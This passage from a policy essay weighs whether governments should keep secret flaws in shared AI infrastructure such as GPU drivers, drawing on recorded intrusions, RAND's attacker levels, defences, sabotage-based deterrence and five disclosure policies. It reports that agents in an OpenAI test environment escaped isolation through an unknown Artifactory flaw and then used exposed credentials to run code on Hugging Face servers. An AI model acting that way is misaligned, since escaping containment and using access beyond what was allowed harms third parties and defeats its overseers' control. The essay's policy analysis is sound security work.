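| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unknown flaw in Artifactory, then exposed credentials and further flaws | Zero-day and exposed credentials |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022 and 2023 | An employee's own access | Insider |

**Ray.** *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a campaign that took over Ray clusters and used them to find and attack others. The intruders exploited Ray's missing authentication, which the researchers consider a flaw and Anyscale does not. The attack could be called an n-day if the researchers are right, but it was not a zero-day under either view.

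The attackers mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, although anyone who can submit jobs to a cluster may also be able to copy models from it. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that the researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they found the first campaign in 2024. The attackers probably took over far fewer servers than that.

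**Langflow.** Attackers began using a severe flaw in Langflow during the patch gap, within 20 hours of the flaw's disclosure, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. The security company Sysdig caught the attempts on decoy servers. In The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), Sysdig concludes that attackers now often exploit severe flaws in popular open-source tools before anyone has published a working exploit.

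**LiteLLM** is an open-source program that companies use to send requests to many AI models through one server. The server is a valuable target because it holds the keys to the company's accounts with model providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes a flaw that let any user with a valid key to the server run commands on it. Researchers then found that attackers could run commands without a key by also exploiting a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM relies on. LiteLLM's makers had released a fix by the time CISA confirmed attacks.

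An earlier attack on LiteLLM used a stolen publishing token rather than a flaw in the program. A criminal group called TeamPCP broke into the project behind Trivy, a tool that checks software for flaws, through a badly configured automated process. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* reports that the group used this access to get LiteLLM's token and release two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These collected passwords and cloud keys from the computers they were installed on. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, reported a data breach as a result. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* notes that the group had used stolen credentials in the same way against Trivy.

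Installing updates promptly would have protected users from the LiteLLM flaw, but it could have led them to install TeamPCP's malicious version. A government could not have prevented TeamPCP's attack by disclosing every flaw it knew of.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began in a test environment at OpenAI. The environment had no direct internet access, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agents in it got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Artifactory, made by the company JFrog, stores copies of software packages so that machines inside a protected network can install them. It isn't AI software, but many kinds of companies use it, so it is a shared component. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw and that JFrog has fixed it.

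According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, the agents next found Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online, and combined them with further flaws to run code on dozens of servers. Secure Blink, a security company, describes some of these flaws as zero-days too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models.

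This case shows that an intruder can reach an AI company through an unknown flaw in a general tool such as Artifactory, which a list of AI components would leave out. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Google's finding of no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure, because Google may not count such tools.

In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters. According to the indictment, he copied the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding already had permission to read the files, so he didn't need to exploit a software flaw, and disclosing such flaws would not have stopped him.

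### The attackers whom public records miss

These cases are weak evidence about a rival state's best hackers. The ShadowRay and TeamPCP attackers wanted money and could choose whichever victims were vulnerable. An intelligence agency that wants one laboratory's newest model can't switch to an easier target, so it may have to get past good defences.

RAND's 2024 study of model weights ranks attackers by "operational capacity" (OC). The resources in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

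| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
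| OC5 | One of the most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years | $1 billion |

RAND estimated how feasible each route to the weights is for attackers at each level, and it expects the strongest attackers to use flaws that the public doesn't know about. Experts and past operations informed this judgement about what agencies can do. RAND had no way to count actual thefts from AI developers.

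Google's review offers some support for RAND's view. Charrier and colleagues linked at least ten of the zero-days used in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024. But criminals used nine, so zero-days are no longer available only to states. Surveillance vendors and their customers used more zero-days than state espionage groups did.

Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were used against security appliances and devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and routers. Most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders, so Google thinks it probably undercounts attacks on them. AI developers need this equipment too, so a government that wants to protect them from theft should consider the firewall flaws it keeps secret as well as those in GPU drivers. A firewall flaw can give intruders their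 first way in.

Attackers have also used flaws in graphics software, though on phones. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack that combined a flaw in the software for Qualcomm's phone GPUs with others in the GPU driver and the Chrome browser. Together, the flaws could let a website escape the browser's protective barrier. Attackers already have the skills to exploit GPU drivers, so the lack of recorded zero-day attacks on data-centre drivers could mean that attackers haven't needed them, that defenders haven't detected them, or both.

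The absence of such attacks from Google's data is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened. If states had carried out five zero-day intrusions into AI clusters, and each had a 20 per cent chance of coming to light, there would be about a one in three chance that Google had heard of none of them.

Developers don't claim to be ready for attackers at the top level. RAND paired each level of attacker with a security level (SL), so a developer at SL5 could probably stop most OC5 operations. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy aimed to stop criminals and untargeted attacks by states, but not states that singled out the company and attacked it through new combinations of flaws or through its staff. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warned that leading laboratories were neither protected against nation states that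 made them a priority target nor on track to have the option of SL5.

Later work has focused on closing this gap. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements, starting with those that take years to meet, such as new buildings and hardware. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, provided developers start now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to training methods and identified 44 ways of stealing them. None of these works measures how secure a particular developer is today, and developers have good reasons not to publish the details.

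### Whether easier routes make a secret flaw harmless

If a hostile party could have broken in anyway, the secret flaw isn't responsible for the whole loss. Let *a* be the chance that the party would have caused the same loss by another route. In the break-even model, keeping the flaw then adds only 1 − a of the loss, so the break-even ratio shrinks in the same proportion. With a = 0.8, it falls from 0.12 to about 0.02 in the slow case, and from 6.4 to 1.3 in the fast one. (If the agency's own operators have other ways into the rival's systems, the value of its operation, B, shrinks too.)

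The value of *a* depends on the developer. It may be close to 1 for a small company with a Ray cluster open to the internet. It should be much lower at a leading laboratory that guards its passwords, checks its packages and installs fixes quickly. The better a developer protects itself against ordinary attacks, the more an unknown flaw matters to an intruder. A board that relied on Google's count of recorded attacks would therefore underestimate the danger unknown flaws pose to the developers with the most valuable models.

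Another problem with the argument from easier routes is that intruders often combine routes instead of choosing one. The imagined GPU driver flaw helps only an intruder who can already run a program on the machine, and a stolen password or a malicious package such as TeamPCP's gives that access. Easy ways in can therefore make a secret driver flaw more dangerous.

Intruders often combined methods in the recorded cases too. OpenAI's agents used both a zero-day and exposed credentials. Verdict's *Google’s threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* describes a different zero-day, which bypassed the second step of a login but worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password.

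But many intruders can also complete the second step without the secret flaw. TeamPCP's malware collected cloud keys directly, and some of those keys might open a storage account without a driver exploit. How much the driver flaw adds depends on whether the developer keeps its most valuable keys away from machines that ordinary staff and downloaded packages can reach.

### Defences that limit the harm of one unknown flaw

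Even when no fix exists, a developer can arrange its systems to limit what an intruder gains from one secret exploit. Some of these arrangements also rely on shared components, so a second secret flaw could defeat them.

A developer can isolate its most sensitive machines from the internet and from most of its own staff. It can also avoid running different users' jobs on the same machine, though this leaves some chips idle. A driver exploit requires an intruder to already be running a program on the machine, and these measures make that harder. They would also have protected the Ray clusters, even without authentication.

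Isolated machines still need software, data and maintenance from outside. At OpenAI these came in through Artifactory, and the agents escaped through it, so the isolation depended on the security of one widely used commercial program. Removing the network connection altogether is stronger but not perfect. Stuxnet reached isolated computers on USB drives, and Peter Williams carried Trenchant's code out on a portable drive. A developer can reduce its dependence on any one program by having staff check packages on a separate machine before moving them across, though this slows down researchers who want new tools every day.

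A developer can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about three months to copy. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced early controls of this kind. They work against both known and unknown flaws, because the thief has to move the data out regardless of which flaw they used to get in.

A thief can shorten the wait by storing each weight less precisely. Cutting the size to a quarter would reduce three months to a little over three weeks, with some loss in the model's quality. A slow theft still gives the developer more time to notice it, but only if somebody is watching the traffic. The limits do little to protect training methods, since hundreds of documents like those Ding took can fit into a few seconds of ordinary traffic. They also don't stop a saboteur, who only needs to send in a small change.

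The equipment that enforces the limit on data transfer is often a shared component as well. Charrier and colleagues found that 21 of the 90 zero-days used in 2025 were in security and networking products. If a developer sets the limit in a commercial firewall, an intruder with a secret flaw in that firewall might remove it. A cable and network port that physically can't carry much data give similar protection without relying on complicated software. A hardware limit like this suits a training cluster better than a public service, which has to send answers to many users at once.

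With confidential computing, some processors and GPUs can shield a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system that hosts it. They can also produce a signed statement of which software is running, which a developer can check before releasing the key that unlocks the weights. An intruder who uses a secret flaw to take control of a cloud company's host system still can't easily read what is inside the shielded area.

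Confidential computing is less useful against the hypothetical driver flaw, because in NVIDIA's design the GPU driver runs inside the shielded area, where the weights are. An intruder who gets an account there could still exploit the flaw. The protection also depends on chips and firmware from a few makers, chiefly NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. In October 2025, academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys and forge the signed statements used to verify that the protection is in place. The attack requires physical access, so it matters most to developers who rent computers in buildings they don't control.

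A flaw in these protective features would deserve a stricter review than most driver flaws. Developers may protect their most valuable models with confidential computing because they expect other layers to fail, and an agency that kept such a flaw secret would leave them relying on a protection it knew was broken.

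## What retention would buy, and the alternatives to it

The best-known case for being able to break into a rival's AI project comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking) could dominate all others, so its rivals would threaten to sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

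### What the strategy asks of hackers

Sabotage under MAIM could escalate from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers MAIM among other ways of handling advanced AI, lists cyberattacks and poisoned models as milder steps than destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It concludes that the stand-off is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The GPU driver flaw could help with both, because an intruder who controls a training machine can read its records as well as corrupt its results.

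Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They wrote that military hackers already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished, rather than the threat of revenge after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. The sabotage has to work before then, but the victim doesn't need to know who carried it out.

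Their essay doesn't address how much of a rival's technology American developers also use. This overlap matters because they want rival projects to stay vulnerable to each other and advise states against protecting AI development in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. On that view, an unfixed flaw in GPU drivers that both sides use might even seem useful.

But criminals and other states could use the same flaw to copy a model instead of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might hope to steal its rivals' best models. A state that couldn't have built a dangerous model could therefore use a shared flaw to steal one.

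A secret flaw also deters nobody by itself. If an agency proved to a rival that it could take over the rival's GPU servers, the rival's engineers would start looking for the flaw. A general reputation for breaking in might deter a rival, but that reputation doesn't depend on keeping any particular flaw secret.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the sabotage would succeed often enough for the threat to be credible. They point out that cyberattacks may not stop development completely, that a state can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere, and that a well-protected project would be hard to hit. In the GPU driver example, the rival could find the tampering and carry on from an earlier saved copy of its model.

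Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping a project for good. A rival that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. They also argue that states can sabotage today's projects because security at most laboratories is very lax. If so, an agency could probably break in without the secret driver flaw, so it would lose little by reporting the flaw.

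### What an operation needs

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) reviewed why publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists hoped. He thinks the main constraint has been a shortage of experts, and he expects AI to ease it.

To spoil a rival's training run, the agency has to get onto the cluster, take control of the right machines, and change the run in a way that does lasting damage without being obvious. The driver flaw helps only with taking control of the machines.

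Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency has a 50 per cent chance of getting onto the cluster, a 90 per cent chance of then taking control with the secret flaw, and a 50 per cent chance of doing lasting damage after that. The operation would succeed 22.5 per cent of the time. If the agency instead reported the flaw and relied on an older one that works 60 per cent of the time, the operation would succeed 15 per cent of the time. In this example, keeping the flaw secret adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

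Experts who understood how the rival trains its models might raise the operation's chance of success more. If they raised the chance of lasting damage from 50 to 80 per cent, the operation would succeed 24 per cent of the time even with the older flaw.

A secret flaw is worth only what it adds to an operation, which can be much less than the operation itself is worth. The same is true for a rival that wants to spoil an American training run. If both sides have equally good alternatives, the flaw is worth less to each of them, so this calculation doesn't settle whether to keep it.

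A spy can use the driver flaw at once and report it afterwards, but an agency that wants to deter a rival has to hold its means of attack until the rival does something alarming, perhaps years later. Under the break-even model, a long wait makes keeping a flaw harder to justify.

How much warning the agency would get is disputed. As Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI systems that do their own research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. If that is possible, the agency would need a working exploit in advance, which is probably the best reason for keeping a stockpile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years.

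If they are right, an agency with a good AI model would have time to look for a new driver flaw after the alarm. That would make MAIM more workable but weaken the case for keeping today's flaw secret.

Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command need access to every American AI company's models, since nobody knows which company will be best at finding flaws next. Such access could partly replace a stockpile. An agency would still have to get onto the rival's network beforehand, because that can take longer than writing an exploit, and it would have less time to test any flaws it found.

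### Other ways into the same laboratory

An agency can often choose between exploiting a flaw in a shared component and getting into a rival's systems another way. The options differ in how many targets they reach, how reliably they work, and how much they endanger the agency's own side.

| Way in | Reach | Reliability | Harm to the agency's own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw in a shared component | Every laboratory that runs it | High while the secret lasts, because the agency can practise on the same product | High, because its own developers run it |
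| Secret flaw in software only the target runs | One laboratory, or one country's laboratories | Uncertain, because the agency may not have a copy to practise on | Very low |
| N-day | Laboratories that haven't installed the fix | Falls as the target updates | Low, because its own developers can install the fix |
| Misconfiguration | Laboratories that made the same mistake | Good until somebody notices | None, unless its own developers made the mistake too |
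| Supply-chain access | Everyone who receives the altered product | High if the target installs it | Low for a delivery to one customer, high for a public package |
| Insider | One laboratory | Depends on one person | Low |

A flaw in a shared component gives access to the most targets, but an agency that wants to get into one laboratory doesn't need most of them. It gains nothing if its driver exploit also works in Toronto or Seoul, even though developers there bear the risk. Access to more targets has some value when the agency doesn't know which laboratory it will need to enter, or expects its target to change software.

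The shared product is also easier to practise on, since the agency can buy the same GPU and test its exploit until the exploit no longer crashes the machine. A crash during a rival's training run would attract the engineers best able to work out what had happened. With software that the rival wrote for itself, such as DeepSeek's training framework, the agency might have to steal a copy first. With a copy, it could use AI tools to help search the code, and any flaw it found would endanger few developers on its own side.

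N-days can remain useful because many organisations are slow to fix them. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and says that many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. A leading AI laboratory is probably faster, but an agency that reported the driver flaw could still use it for a while against a rival that was slow to update.

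Supply-chain access can be as dangerous to the agency's own side as a shared flaw. TeamPCP's malicious versions of LiteLLM reached whoever installed them, and an agency that tampered with a public package would also have trouble confining the damage. Altering one customer's shipment of servers in transit is safer for everyone else but much harder to arrange. If the customer finds the alteration, the server maker's other customers will wonder whether their servers were altered too.

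An insider may be worth more than any exploit, because a person who works on the training run can explain it as well as tamper with it. But recruiting an insider can take years, and the rival may catch them or turn them into a double agent, so an agency can't simply recruit one when it needs to replace a driver flaw. It can try several ways of getting into the rival's project at once, and the more it has, the less it gives up by reporting any one flaw.

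### Former officials on both sides

In September 2026 Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued that the United States needs to change how it decides which software flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI tools are finding so many. They recall that NSA hackers wanted to report some flaws because they were so dangerous. An agency's attackers and defenders therefore don't always disagree about which flaws to keep secret.

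Daniel expects the flood to change software. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he hoped that within two or three years developers would use AI tools to find flaws before releasing their products. He also repeated Rob Joyce's description of the flood as a great cleansing forest fire of old software. If that happens, many secret flaws will lose their value regardless of what a review board decides. Those that survive will be rarer, so agencies will want even more to keep them secret.

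In 2017, Joyce defended keeping flaws by comparing disclosing everything to unilateral disarmament. He was right that American disclosures wouldn't persuade other governments to stop looking for flaws. If the NSA reported the driver flaw, a Chinese agency would still keep every other flaw it had, possibly including several in the same driver.

But the comparison with disarmament fits secret flaws poorly. Missiles may deter a country's enemies, but a secret driver exploit doesn't, since rival agencies would look for ways into American clusters whether or not the NSA had a way into theirs. Joyce's argument shows that disclosing a flaw gives up the intelligence or sabotage it would have made possible, but not that this loss is reason enough to keep the flaw secret when it also exposes American models.

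### Five policies for the driver flaw

A government could choose among at least five clear rules for cases like the GPU driver. One of them, disclosure by default, is close to a published proposal. The other four were drawn up here for comparison, though some have partial precedents.

| Policy | When the government's own developers are safe from the flaw | When the agency can use it against the rival | Origin |
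|---|---|---|---|
| Retention by default | After somebody else reports it and they install the fix | While it stays secret | Constructed |
| Disclosure by default for shared AI components | After the maker releases a fix and they install it | Only before the rival installs the fix | Close to a think tank's proposal |
| Retention with a fixed expiry date | After the expiry date, once they install the fix | Until the expiry date, and then during the patch gap | Constructed, by analogy with researchers' deadlines |
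| Quiet protection | Soon, if they belong to the chosen group | While it stays secret | Constructed, with a partial precedent |
| Joint review with allies | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision | Constructed |

### Retention by default

Under retention by default, the NSA team keeps the driver flaw unless another agency proves it should not. The team gets a way into the rival's cluster for as long as the secret lasts, and it doesn't have to explain a sensitive operation to officials from other departments. An official who wants the flaw fixed would have to show that a rival has found it, which is very hard to do before an attack.

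The policy gets worse as flaws become easier to find. At the slow rate in the break-even model, each flaw has roughly a 5 per cent chance per year of reaching a hostile party. If the agency used AI tools to find 50 flaws in the same driver and kept them all secret, the chance that at least one would reach a hostile party within a year would be about 92 per cent, assuming the chances are independent. The fiftieth flaw would be of little use to the agency, because one may be enough to take over a machine.

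A sensible agency might keep two or three flaws and report the rest, which would already be a large change from keeping flaws by default. It would have to choose carefully which ones to report, since the chip maker might find the secret flaws while fixing the reported ones.

### Disclosure by default

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), urges the executive branch to work with companies to find, prioritise and fix flaws. It doesn't single out AI components. A rule for them could use a list of products that important developers run. An agency that found a flaw in a listed product would have to report it within a few days, unless the review board agreed to an exception.

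For the driver flaw, the rule would protect developers in the United States and allied countries, but the agency would lose most of its operation. The government could also convey more urgency than an ordinary report does. When researchers found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, the NSA issued a warning, according to Bloomberg Opinion. With a similar warning about the driver, the government could tell AI developers that they shouldn't wait for a training run to end before installing the update.

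AI developers might still wait to install an update. Daniel told AFP that most businesses used to test updates at length because they wouldn't risk breaking anything, but that they no longer have the time. Suppose an update has a 1 per cent chance of ruining a developer's $100 million training run, an expected loss of $1 million. Installing it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $100 million theft by more than one percentage point. Since the developer can't measure the chance of theft, a specific warning from the government could change its decision.

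The makers may be overloaded too. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports VulnCheck's count of 100,000 flaws found in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Cyber researcher Marcus Hutchins feared that software maintainers would burn out and give up. NVIDIA can afford more engineers than a volunteer project, so disclosure would probably work better for its driver than for a small package that the same clusters use.

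If the list named only AI products, it would miss the firewalls and package stores through which intruders reach AI developers. An agency could also avoid the rule by buying a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or by classifying it as a misconfiguration, as the VEP charter already allows. To protect AI developers, the rule would have to close those exceptions for everything on the list.

Disclosure also makes the rival's cluster safer, which supporters of MAIM would see as a drawback. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends that states rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Under his approach, fixing a shared driver is an advantage because it makes both sides harder to attack at the same time, and neither has to trust the other's promises.

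### Retention with a fixed expiry date

Security researchers already set deadlines for the companies they report flaws to. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the maker. ITPro reports that Project Zero will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic is moving from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others. One reason it gave is that it is seeing more rediscovery, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

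These deadlines begin when the maker learns of the flaw. An expiry date for a government's secret would begin when the agency finds it and would end with a report to the maker. With the fast discovery rates from the break-even model, the chance that a hostile party gets the driver flaw before any friendly party does is about 4 per cent over 30 days, against 26 per cent over a year. (The yearly figure is less than 12 times the monthly one because, as the months pass, a friendly party is more and more likely to have found the flaw already and had it fixed.)

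An expiry date suits spying better than deterrence. The agency could use the driver flaw for a month to see how far the rival had got, and then report it. It could also prepare and test a fix during that month, so that the chip maker could release one soon after the report. But if the agency wanted to keep the flaw for a possible crisis in two years, a 30-day limit would be much the same as immediate disclosure, and the agency would have to keep finding new flaws to stay ready.

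The deadline could also encourage attacks. An agency with a week left might use the exploit because it would soon lose the chance, even if nothing about the rival's project justified the risk. Requiring separate approval for operations near the deadline would help, though officials could rush that decision too.

Extensions are the most likely way for the policy to fail. An agency in the middle of a valuable operation will always have a reason to ask for another month, and after a few extensions the expiry date means little. A government could allow one extension at most, and only after somebody outside the agency had looked for signs that others knew of the flaw. The retention period would also have to run from the day of discovery, because otherwise an agency could delay the expiry date by submitting the flaw late.

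### Quiet protection

Quiet protection is meant to remove the conflict. The government helps American and allied AI developers close the driver flaw on their own machines, tells nobody else, and keeps using the flaw against the rival. Project Glasswing is a partial precedent, because Anthropic chose which organisations could repair their software first. But a company that repairs its product through Glasswing can release the fix to all its customers, while quiet protection works only if the rival doesn't get the fix.

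If the plan worked, the agency would be in a position close to the Allies' with Enigma. The flaw would still be in a shared product, but the agency's own side would no longer be exposed to it.

The government could ask NVIDIA to make a special version of the driver, but China's reporting rules would require the company to tell the Chinese ministry about the flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. According to Mondaq's *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean For European And US Cybersecurity*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to have no known exploitable flaws. This applies to products as they go on sale, starting in December 2027. To comply, NVIDIA would have to give the repaired driver to every customer in Europe, including small companies and universities that no government had chosen. With so many copies in circulation, the rival could easily get one.

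Developers could sometimes fix a flaw without NVIDIA. The company publishes the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the operating system's core, so a skilled team could build a corrected version. It doesn't publish the source code for the firmware that runs on the chip, so developers would need the company's help to fix a flaw there.

Even a private repair is hard to keep secret. Suppose ten developers each need 20 engineers to install and maintain it. If each of those 200 people had a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 87 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it would still be about 18 per cent. Large AI developers employ people from many countries, who change jobs often, and the government couldn't easily ask a company to keep half its engineers away from its own driver.

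Maintainers of open-source software such as PyTorch or vLLM ordinarily fix a flaw by changing code that anyone can read. The rival gets the fix when everyone else does, and can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This took Himanshu Anand half an hour in a case The Decoder described. The maintainers could disguise the fix as a routine improvement, but the rival would still receive it with its next update and might be able to detect the disguised fix with AI tools.

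The government would therefore have to give selected developers a private version. PyTorch's licence allows a company to change the code without publishing its changes. Linux's licence is stricter, because anyone who passes on a changed version has to let the recipients pass it on too. In either case the developers would have to add the private fix again whenever the public code around it changed, which could happen every few weeks in a project like vLLM. An engineer who carelessly contributed the company's version back to the project would also make the fix public.

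If customers discovered that a chip maker had given some of them a safer driver and knowingly left others exposed, they would have good reason to distrust its other updates. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and the company denied that there were any. Proof of a two-tier driver would seem to confirm such suspicions. Chinese laboratories would probably move to Huawei's chips sooner, and the agency would lose the shared component it was trying to exploit. American customers might also wonder which version they had been given.

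Volunteer maintainers would have similar reasons to object. If they learned that a government had found a flaw in their code, fixed it for its friends and left it in everyone else's copy, they might stop accepting its help, including genuine fixes.

Secretly protecting only one side is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want both sides' projects to stay vulnerable. A rival that discovered the protection could reasonably suspect preparation for an attack. A public fix would cause less alarm because the rival could install it too.

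### Joint review with allies

Under the last policy, allied governments would decide together whether to keep the driver flaw secret. British officials could explain what would happen if somebody used it against Isambard-AI, and French or Japanese officials could do the same for their own developers. An American board that consulted only its own departments would probably give little weight to harm in those countries.

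Allies might also know about the flaw. If the Americans learned that the Canadian agency had already found it, they would have a good reason to report it, because a second team had been able to find it. The two agencies could check for a match using ExTRUST, a system for comparing secret flaws, without revealing the rest of their collections, but they would still have to agree on what to do next.

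Governments already cooperate on flaws that are public. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is taking a leading role in the American-run public catalogue of flaws. Sharing a secret flaw requires much more trust, because any government that hears about it could use it or report it without asking the others.

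A joint review would also give more people access to descriptions of unfixed flaws. A shared register would tempt thieves as much as Gold Eagle's collection does. The allies could discuss each flaw in person and leave the technical details with the agency that found it, but then the others would have to trust that agency's account of how dangerous the flaw was.

The result would depend heavily on who had the final say. If any ally could insist on disclosure, the policy would come close to disclosure by default for components that all the allies run. If the US government could overrule the others, they would take on the risk of knowing the secret without gaining the power to get the flaw fixed. A vote among intelligence agencies alone could be worse than either, since all of them might want to use the flaw.

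The VEP charter also lets an understanding with a foreign government keep a flaw out of the American review. If the allies agreed to keep the driver flaw secret, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments might never consider it. A joint review would therefore have to supplement the national one, with a rule that no agreement between allies could remove a flaw from the board's consideration.
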